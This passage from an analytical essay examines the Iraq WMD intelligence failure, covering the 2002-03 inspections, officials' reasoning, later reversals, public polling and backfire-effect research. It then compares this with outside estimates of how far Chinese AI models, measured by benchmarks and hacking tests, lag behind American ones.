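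The main problem with Rovner's theory is that some of the worst errors predate the pressure he describes. In 2001 the CIA was already wrong about the aluminum tubes and already relying on Curveball. The larger estimate of chemical weapons did appear in 2002, but the satellite photographs of trucks could have led analysts to it without encouragement from the White House.

Pressure better explains what happened to those conclusions afterward. It can explain why public documents left out caveats and why the agencies were reluctant to reconsider claims they had published. Rovner repeats a story from a CIA division that was trying to follow up a source who contradicted the official view. When an officer asked for a meeting at headquarters, a colleague reportedly replied that it was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change". Analysts would have known which opinions were welcome even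 if they never felt pressed to change their own.

### The attacks on Iran

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 partly followed the same preventive reasoning, but Iran really had enrichment plants and highly enriched uranium, which IAEA inspectors had measured. The dispute was about whether it would build a bomb and how soon. US agencies judged in March 2025 that it was not building one, and that June the United States joined Israel in bombing its nuclear sites. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, and President Donald Trump said that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote to senators that Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes, according to *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026). The head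 of the IAEA said he had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. But Gabbard also told a House committee that Iran still intended to rebuild and was refusing inspectors access to key sites (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026), and the CIA's director said that its nuclear work was continuing (Jewish Insider, 2026). Intent and blocked inspections could support the kind of attack on suspicion that Debs and Monteiro describe, but they do not support Trump's two-week claim, which resembles the exaggerations about Iraq. The war did not remove the uncertainty, and in November the fate of 441 kilograms of uranium was still in question, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

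## What contrary evidence did to the belief

UN inspectors searched Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no hidden stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no nuclear program, but the American and British governments still believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stocks either. The two governments then changed their minds, though many American voters did not.

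### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

The inspectors returned under Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on November 8, 2002. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and demanded a full declaration of its programs and immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice and could ask to interview Iraqis in private or abroad. The Congressional Research Service noted that many people expected little from the inspections because Iraq had thwarted earlier ones.

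The declaration Iraq delivered on December 7 ran to about 12,000 pages, most of which repeated what Iraq had told the UN in the 1990s. It said Iraq had run no banned programs since 1991. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee complained that Iraq had made no serious attempt to answer UNSCOM's old questions or the points in the British dossier of September 2002. The complaint about UNSCOM's questions was fair, but in citing the dossier the committee judged the declaration against its own government's claims, which the UN had never required Iraq to answer. Blix told the Security Council on December 19 that he could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's denials.

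The declaration did little to clear Iraq, but it was weak evidence that Iraq had weapons, because a government that had stopped its programs in the 1990s and lost the records would also have had little new to report.

Iraq published a detailed rebuttal of the British dossier in October. British officials called it "long on rhetoric and short on detail" and decided not to answer it. The Iraq Inquiry found that nobody considered the risk Iraq was taking by publishing specific denials that inspectors might soon prove false.

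Between November 27 and March 17, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 sites new to inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) said that his teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going, and that chemical and biological samples had so far matched Iraq's declarations. He also said that the trucks in one of the satellite images Powell had shown the Council could just as easily have been doing routine work.

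The inspectors did find some banned or suspicious items, including 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agent and less than a quart of a chemical used to make mustard gas. They also learned that Iraq had imported 380 engines for its missiles but declared only 131, which showed that it was still lying about its missile work. Nothing the inspectors found pointed to current production of chemical or biological weapons.

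Iraq's largest act of disarmament was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles. Iraq had declared the missile and insisted that it was legal, but a panel of international experts calculated that it could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq gave in and began destroying the missiles on March 1. By March 17 it had destroyed 72, according to the IAEA (2003). The final UN count was lower. In June, Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had declared as deployed, and that half the warheads and almost all the engines were still intact.

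### The reports of March 7

Blix and ElBaradei gave their last major briefing before the war on March 7, 2003. The foreign ministers of most Security Council members came to New York for it (UN Security Council, *4714th meeting*, 2003).

Blix said that inspectors were getting prompt access to sites, with far less trouble than UNSCOM had met, and that this might well be due to outside pressure. They had looked for the mobile biological plants and found only food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment. Using ground-penetrating radar, they had found no underground weapons plants. Since the end of January Iraq had become more active, digging up bombs it had destroyed in 1991 and naming many of the people who took part in the destruction. Blix would not call this the "immediate" cooperation the resolution demanded, because it had come three to four months late. He also thought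 that a government able to name these people must have records of what they had destroyed.

ElBaradei was more definite, reporting that after 218 inspections the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Its experts had concluded that the aluminum tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that the papers on uranium from Niger were not authentic. They had traced the magnets Iraq had bought to uses in missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. ElBaradei added that most of Iraq's factories had deteriorated over the previous four years as foreign support ended and skilled workers left. This evidence about Iraq's capability did not depend on whether inspectors found a particular object.

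The IAEA had rejected the main evidence for a nuclear program almost two weeks before the invasion. Unlike American analysts, it had been able to read Iraq's design documents, compare signatures and visit factories.

### How Washington and London explained the results

Powell told the Council on March 7 that the question was whether Saddam had decided to disarm, not how many inspectors there were or how much time they had. If Saddam had decided to, Powell argued, Iraq would hand over its mobile laboratories, and nobody would need to search for underground facilities "that we know exist". He called the day's reports a catalogue of non-cooperation. He also recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from deciding that Iraq had no nuclear program.

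Powell's comparison with 1991 had some force, because inspectors had been badly wrong then. But they now had twelve years of knowledge about Iraq's scientists and factories, and much stronger powers. The rest of his argument assumed what it was meant to prove, since Iraq could hand over laboratories only if they existed. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, likewise asked for a decision to "yield to the inspectors all of its weapons of mass destruction", which a disarmed Iraq could not have done.

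British intelligence had an explanation for the empty searches before they began. In October 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee judged that Saddam was confident he could hide his weapons and that inspectors would not know where to look without specific intelligence. When the inspectors found nothing, this forecast seemed to have come true. John Scarlett, the committee's chairman, wrote on March 17, 2003 that the lack of finds was "disappointing" but "not wholly unexpected". The inspectors would also have found nothing if Iraq had no weapons, but nobody had forecast that.

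The Iraq Inquiry published several examples of how officials fitted awkward reports into the same explanation:

| Report or observation | How British intelligence read it | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| In late November Saddam was confident that inspectors would find nothing | He trusted his methods of concealment | There was nothing to find |
| Iraq seemed unworried that thousands of people might reveal the secret | Brutal discipline kept them silent | They had no such secret to reveal |
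| Days before the invasion, Saddam had not asked about chemical weapons | Iraq had taken them apart and dispersed them | Iraq had none |
| Scientists resisted private interviews | They could expose the weapons | They feared Saddam's police, or Iraq feared spies |

None of the British readings was absurd, since Iraq was a brutal police state that had hidden weapons before. But the reports fitted the possibility that Iraq was not hiding weapons at least as well. Scarlett wrote in January that he was struck by how Iraq could move materials and documents around the country and handle surprise visits to hundreds of sites without any major slip. He took this as a sign of Saddam's grip on the population, but it could also have made him ask whether the concealment was happening.

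Officials treated Iraq's late cooperation in much the same way. They took its resistance to inspectors as a sign that it had something to hide, and dismissed its cooperation as a response to the troops on its border. Straw and Powell were right that the troops had led Iraq to cooperate, as Blix himself suggested. But Iraq's reason for cooperating did not show what weapons it still had. A government trying to avoid an invasion would have had reason to destroy a few dozen missiles whether or not it had anthrax. Digging up old bombs and naming the people who had destroyed them was stronger evidence of disarmament, because it gave inspectors new ways to catch Iraq in a lie. It was still far from proof, because Iraq might have destroyed some weapons and kept others.

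The searches also tested the intelligence. Britain and the United States were giving UNMOVIC lists of places to look. If agencies name 20 sites, and each tip independently has a one in five chance of being right, there is only about a 1 percent chance that inspectors will find nothing at any of them. Such a result should lower confidence in the sources, even though weapons might still exist elsewhere. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that inspectors had found something at only three of the suggested sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any.

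Some people in the British government noticed the problem. Straw wrote to Blair on January 3 that "reality has not matched the expectation generated by the intelligence". He worried about how to justify a war without a dramatic find, but he did not conclude that the intelligence might be wrong. Blair's officials called such a find a "silver bullet", and on January 9 the intelligence chief Richard Dearlove put the chance of getting one at 50/50. According to Dearlove's office, Blair ended their meeting by saying, "Richard, my fate is in your hands." By then some of Dearlove's officers doubted an important source who had promised more evidence but not delivered it.

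The Iraq Inquiry concluded that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor the policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons or programs. It thought the committee should have formally reassessed its judgments after Blix's report of February 14, or at the latest after March 7. Scarlett had agreed in early January to retest several standing judgments, such as those on the cohesion of Saddam's government and the attitudes of Iraq's neighbors, but not those on Iraq's weapons. Asked later why the lack of finds had not caused more doubt, he described the reaction as "well it's there" and said people had concluded that UNMOVIC wasn't much use.

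Minor reports also sustained the belief. Tim Dowse, who ran the Foreign Office's nonproliferation department, told the inquiry that a new low-level report of Iraqis hiding things arrived every few days. He admitted that these reports might not have looked strong if anyone had analyzed them properly, but together they made officials surer that the weapons were there. The reports were easier to believe because Iraq was in fact hiding some things, including its missile imports.

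Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, reached a different view from inside the government. He resigned from the cabinet on March 17, after a private briefing from Scarlett, and told Parliament that Iraq probably had no weapon of mass destruction in the usual sense of something it could deliver against a city. Even Cook thought Iraq probably still had biological toxins and battlefield chemical shells. The next day Blair told Parliament that it was "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam had decided on his own to destroy his weapons, as he had in fact done twelve years earlier.

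### What more months could have established

Blix told the Council on March 7 that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". France proposed progress reports every three weeks and was willing to shorten the 120 days an earlier resolution allowed for judging Iraq's progress. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a deadline within days.

The extra time would have settled more about some kinds of weapons than others. Ana Palacio, the Spanish foreign minister, supported the deadline but accepted that inspectors might get results on nuclear material and missiles even without Iraq's goodwill, though not on chemical and biological weapons.

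| Subject | Position when inspectors left | What more months might have added | What would probably have stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | No sign of revival at 148 sites | A firm finding that Iraq had no program | Hidden drawings or small-scale research |
| Missiles | Destruction of the Al Samoud 2 half finished | Complete destruction, and a ruling on a second new model | Undeclared parts |
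| Biological bombs | Remains of 128 of the 157 declared bombs | A fuller count of those destroyed | Whether Iraq had declared all it made |
| Bulk anthrax | Traces at the places where Iraq said it had destroyed it | Interviews with those who did the work | How much Iraq had made |
| Mobile or underground plants | None found | Random checks on roads and more radar surveys | Places nobody had thought to search |

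The extra time would have been very valuable on nuclear weapons, because a formal finding that Iraq had no nuclear program would have removed the most frightening part of the case for war. In January ElBaradei said that the IAEA should be able to give credible assurance "within the next few months", according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). In February he added that inspectors with strong powers could assess whether a country had a nuclear program even without its full cooperation, as UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* (2003) reported.

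Physical evidence supported Iraq's account of destroying biological bombs but could not show whether Iraq had made others. In a few weeks of digging, Iraq uncovered the remains of 104 bombs, in addition to the 24 that UNSCOM had found. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that the liquid in two intact bombs contained anthrax DNA and that a laboratory later identified its strain.

Interviews might have helped establish what happened to the anthrax. Inspectors held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested, and they left before they could question the people who said they had destroyed it. Yet Blix doubted that anyone could speak freely while Saddam ruled. According to Rihab Taha, fear of Saddam had already kept her staff from telling inspectors where they poured the anthrax, and a few more months of inspections would not have removed that fear.

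Even successful inspections would have left a list of unaccounted-for items. In June 2003 Blix admitted that his inspectors had not shortened the list they inherited, but warned against assuming that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". The UN planned to keep monitoring Iraq indefinitely after the searches so that it would notice any attempt to restart a program. Governments would still have had to accept that a small quantity of old agent might remain.

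The main argument against waiting was that Iraq's cooperation might not last. Straw said that more than 200,000 American and British troops had produced the cooperation and could not stay in the desert forever. Powell pointed out that Iraq had promised full access under threat of attack in early 1998, and that inspectors had left before the end of that year. This was a serious objection to monitoring without a time limit, but a much weaker one to a few more months of inspections, which could have settled the nuclear question while the troops were still there.

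### How the governments changed their minds

The invasion removed the obstacles that officials had blamed for the inspectors' failure to find weapons, but the officials did not change their minds at once. In late May 2003, Bush told a Polish television interviewer that the United States had found the weapons, referring to the two captured trailers. In October, David Kay told Congress that the Iraq Survey Group had found no weapons but that it was too early to say there were none. He also described dozens of "program-related activities", and Bush used a similar phrase in his State of the Union address in January 2004.

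A week after that speech, Kay told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "we were almost all wrong, and I certainly include myself here". He was a persuasive witness because he had expected to find the weapons and had led the search for them. He still supported the war, saying that Iraq had breached its obligations and might have become more dangerous as its government decayed and scientists looked for buyers.

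Duelfer's report, published on October 6, 2004, largely ended the argument inside the American and British governments. The next day, Bush said that Iraq had not had the weapons American intelligence had believed were there. Blair had already told his party in late September that the evidence of actual biological and chemical weapons had turned out to be wrong. The intelligence agencies also withdrew much of the intelligence they had relied on. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service canceled three important streams of reporting in 2003 and 2004, and the Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed its old judgments in December 2004, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

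Neither leader said that the war had been a mistake. Bush and Vice President Cheney now stressed Duelfer's finding that Saddam had wanted to restart his programs after sanctions ended. They accepted the new facts about the weapons but still defended the war, giving more weight to Saddam's intent, which the ISG had found much harder to establish.

The ISG could change official minds where UNMOVIC could not, partly because it had access to captured documents and to prisoners who no longer answered to Saddam. It also worked for the governments that had made the mistake, so they could not easily dismiss it as weak or naive. And the invasion was already over, so officials could accept the evidence without having to call it off.

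### The claim that the weapons went to Syria

Another explanation for the missing weapons was that Iraq had moved them to Syria. Israel's prime minister, Ariel Sharon, suggested in December 2002 that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons there. In October 2003 James Clapper, who ran the US agency responsible for satellite imagery, said he believed that weapons material had "unquestionably" left Iraq. He relied on pictures of heavy traffic toward Syria just before the war. Georges Sada, a former Iraqi air force general, claimed in a 2006 book that converted airliners had flown chemical weapons to Syria in 2002, but he had heard this from others.

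The ISG judged in a March 2005 addendum that an official transfer of weapons to Syria was unlikely. None of the senior Iraqis it questioned admitted knowing of such a transfer, and all denied knowing of any leftover weapons that Iraq could have sent. But violence in Iraq had forced investigators to stop before they followed every lead, and they could not rule out that someone had unofficially moved a limited amount of material.

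This leaves a small possibility that some old shells or equipment crossed the border. It does not support the belief of 2002, because the people who had made the weapons would still have remembered making them, even if trucks had carried the weapons away. Satellite pictures of traffic are also weak evidence. People move money, families and looted goods before a war too, and the prewar mistake about tankers at ammunition depots shows that such pictures can be misread.

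### What Americans believed

American voters had much less reason than officials to study the findings, and polls suggest that many never accepted them. The questions differed, however, and the answers do not form a single trend:

| Poll | Statement | Share who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Program on International Policy Attitudes, summer 2003 | US forces had found WMD in Iraq | 22% |
| Harris, February 2005 | Iraq had WMD when the United States invaded | 36% |
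| Harris, July 2006 | The same | 50% |
| YouGov for Dartmouth College, 2012 | The same | 63% of Republicans, 15% of Democrats |
| Fairleigh Dickinson University, published January 2015 | US forces found an active WMD program | 42% (51% of Republicans, 32% of Democrats) |

The statement in the 2015 poll was the most clearly false, because nobody ever reported finding an active program. The 42 percent included people who thought it only "probably" true. Some may have guessed or half-remembered real news. In October 2014 *The New York Times* had reported that American troops found about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, and that these injured some soldiers. Iraq had made them all before 1991, but they were real chemical weapons, so a person who said in 2006 or 2012 that Iraq "had WMD" was not literally wrong.

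A similar confusion may explain why the Harris figure rose so sharply in 2006. A month before that poll, two Republican members of Congress, Rick Santorum and Pete Hoekstra, announced that coalition forces had recovered about 500 old munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin. Santorum said this meant WMD had been found. Their announcement probably had some effect, though two polls are not enough to prove it.

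Belief also varied with news source. Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) reported in *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* that 33 percent of people who got most of their news from Fox thought the weapons had been found, compared with 11 percent of those who relied on public broadcasting. People choose news that suits them, so this does not show how much of the difference the broadcasters caused.

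Polls may also overstate how many people sincerely hold the belief. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers greatly reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. Some people who tell a pollster that Iraq had the weapons may mainly be expressing support for Bush or the war.

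### Experiments on correcting the belief

While the war was still in the news, psychologists began studying how people handled corrections. In *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues (2005) showed about 860 people in the United States, Australia and Germany statements about events in the war. Some statements were true, some were invented, and some came from news reports that the media had later retracted, such as a claim that Iraqi forces had executed prisoners of war. Participants said whether they remembered each event, believed it and knew of a retraction.

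Australians and Germans who knew a story had been retracted tended to believe it less. In the American group, knowing about a retraction made no clear difference. Lewandowsky and colleagues explained this by saying that people who doubted the official reasons for the war paid more attention to corrections, and that the American group had fewer such people. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to be suspicious or to hear a correction, so other differences between the groups could have played a part.

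In a 2005 experiment reported in *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 American students a news story in which Bush defended the war by citing the risk that Saddam would pass weapons to terrorists. A random half also read that Duelfer had found no stockpiles or active production. The researchers then asked all the students whether they agreed that Iraq had an active program and large stockpiles but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons right before American forces arrived.

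Among conservatives, the correction raised agreement from about a third to nearly two-thirds. This became known as the "backfire effect", and many people took it to mean that facts can strengthen false beliefs. The evidence was thin from the start. Few of the 130 students were conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006 with about 200 students and a simpler question, the effect did not appear among conservatives as a whole.

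The wording of the first question may have mattered a great deal. It combined a claim that the weapons existed with an explanation of why nobody had found them. People who already believed in the weapons had a new reason to accept that explanation once they learned that the search had failed. British intelligence had reasoned in a similar way about the inspectors' searches that found nothing.

Wood and Porter (2019) tested backfire on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected misleading statements by politicians on 52 issues. Corrections generally moved people toward the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome to their party. On Iraq, backfire appeared among conservatives when the survey question used Nyhan and Reifler's long wording, but disappeared when Wood and Porter asked a simpler question.

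Nyhan and Reifler then worked with their critics on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020), in which they corrected false or misleading claims that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. Similarly, Bush and Blair accepted in 2004 that the weapons had not existed but continued to defend the war.

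If corrections usually work, something else must explain why so many Americans still believed in the weapons years later. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argued that the effect of a correction fades and that politicians and partisan media keep repeating the original claim. Participants in an experiment answer questions minutes after reading a correction, but a voter might have heard about Duelfer's report once in 2004 and then about Santorum's claim about 500 munitions two years later.

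## What outsiders know about China's AI progress, and how far the Iraq comparison holds

UN inspectors in Iraq were looking for weapons that no longer existed, whereas China's AI industry plainly exists and gives away some of its best products. Outsiders disagree about what the Chinese government wants from Chinese models and how far those models are behind American ones. Estimates of the gap published during 2026 ranged from zero to about nine months.

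### What can be tested and what cannot

Training an AI model produces billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it can do. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), publish theirs. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models and test them on any task, and the company cannot watch the tests or swap in a different model. UN inspectors in Iraq rarely had such direct evidence.

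Outsiders cannot tell from the weights how much the model cost to train or whether the company has a better one. Companies can use a model privately for some time before outsiders learn of it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an article by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that employees of the American company Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. Anthropic then gave the model only to trusted organizations that defend computer systems, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

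A Chinese analyst therefore had to judge Mythos Preview mostly from what Anthropic published. In some ways, Chinese observers have less access than American ones, who can at least download leading Chinese models. Chinese observers have also drawn alarming conclusions. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers exploit security flaws.

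Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power each country has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Such estimates don't show who rents the chips or what they are used for.

Military use is harder to observe. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation in November 2026. One annex covers Z.ai and the Chinese army's cyberspace force, and another is classified. Readers cannot evaluate the classified evidence, just as the public could not evaluate most of the intelligence on Iraq in 2002.

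### The eight-month estimate

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained the model on their answers.

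CAISI then put the models on a single scale with a method from exam research called item response theory. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

CAISI reports a model's ability in points. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI also estimated the gap in months by checking when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

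DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. They were not necessarily false, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated one of the company's tests. Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
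| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

A company that published only the first three rows could truthfully report a near tie. The last three did not appear in DeepSeek's report.

CAISI has its own interests because it is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American technology to sell. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Some of its tests are not public, to keep the answers out of training data, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

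### Why leaderboards show a smaller gap

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, found a much smaller gap on public leaderboards. Some leaderboards, such as Arena, rank models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. If the best American model had a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese model were 3 percent lower, at 1,455, the usual formula implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. But many people ask questions both models can answer, so a close vote is weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest tasks.

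Other percentage estimates of the gap have the same problem. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to investors, put Chinese models 6 percent behind in June 2026, compared with 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. These percentages do not convert into months, and the gap varies by test. On CAISI's tests, the same DeepSeek model was 3 points behind in competition mathematics and 33 points behind on abstract puzzles.

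### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that the "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". The evidence came mainly from Arena, where Kimi beat the leading American models at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking, and cost 40 percent less. Axios noted that American companies had newer models on the way.

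A week later, the British and American government testing centers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to write attacks on 41 real flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In another, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, something only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests.

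The tests were preliminary and measured only hacking. The simulated network had no defenders, and Kimi's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. Still, the tests showed that Kimi had not caught up in everything.

Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, none on hacking. Kimi beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to Moonshot's own figures. Scaling01 pointed out that the list also had no serious mathematics benchmarks. Kimi was behind a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

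The same analyst then measured Kimi's overall lag in two ways. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese companies have concentrated on. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, though Kimi's score was the analyst's own calculation from early results.

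Both figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi. Chinese companies may need longer than that to match the current American frontier. Scaling01 estimated that Moonshot or Z.ai would take almost nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview overall. If American progress is speeding up, the backward-looking figures understate how far behind Chinese companies are.

### The estimates from autumn 2026

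By September, Kimi had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, ABC News reported. It fell because American companies had released better models. A ranking made days after one company's release and weeks before another's can give a misleading picture of the race.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the next surprise. In August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that Z.ai also claimed GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Z.ai's warning was also good advertising, so by itself it was weak evidence of the model's ability. Once the weights were out, others could test the model, and CAISI found that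 it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could.

It still trailed the newest American models. In October, Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

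The House committees wrote in November that the assumption that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" no longer held in cybersecurity. They could be right about the danger even if Epoch's estimate of the gap is still correct, because a model that can break into a poorly defended bank is dangerous whether or not a better one exists.

The main estimates in months were these:

| Date | Chinese model | What the test covered | Estimated lag |
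|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, partly with non-public tests | About 8 months |
| July 2026, scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, mostly agents and coding | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026, scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026, Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Other studies gave figures within this range. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and similar in hacking to one from February 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It said it had probably underestimated these models slightly,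 because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

The gap may also be growing again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

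### Why the measures disagree

People disagree partly because they mean different things by the gap. A company choosing a coding tool may care more about its price and how well it builds web pages than about how well it solves abstract puzzles. For that customer, Kimi might have erased the American lead. A government worried about hacking or the long-term race needs different tests.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of benchmarks cannot measure the gap between leader and follower over time. Once the best models solve nearly everything on an old benchmark, the follower can catch up on it while falling behind on newer, harder tasks.

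Chinese models may also be better at familiar tests than at new kinds of work. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong but generalize less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's scores on non-public tests fit his view. Distillation could be one reason, since it might teach a model to reproduce good answers without all the ability behind them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggested that this could explain Kimi's uneven results. That is plausible, but Moonshot would get the same pattern if it had put more effort into coding than into hacking.

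A low score can also be deliberate. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A poor result on a hacking test would therefore not show that the model was weak at other tasks.

All these estimates compare released models. If an American company keeps its best model private for three months and a Chinese company keeps its own private for one, a five-month gap between releases means the Chinese company is actually seven months behind. Nobody outside the companies knows those delays well enough to correct for them.

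Almost everyone who publishes a figure on China's AI progress would benefit from a particular result. Chinese companies want customers to think their models match the best. American companies want investors to think their lead is large, but a small lead is more useful when they ask Congress for export controls or lighter regulation. The House committees recommended building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, so they had reason to stress the threat. These interests are a reason to examine the methods behind a figure, though they do not show that it is wrong.

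### The dispute over what China wants

Even a precise measure of the gap would not show whether the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. Supporters of such a race can cite Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that general intelligence was the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of going on to superintelligence.

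Those statements are good evidence of what some companies want, though executives also make them to attract staff and investors. They are weaker evidence of what the state wants. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aimed to get factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. People who doubt that Beijing is racing to superintelligence put more weight on plans like this than on executives' speeches. According to ABC News, Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also for control of the risks and a global framework for governing AI.

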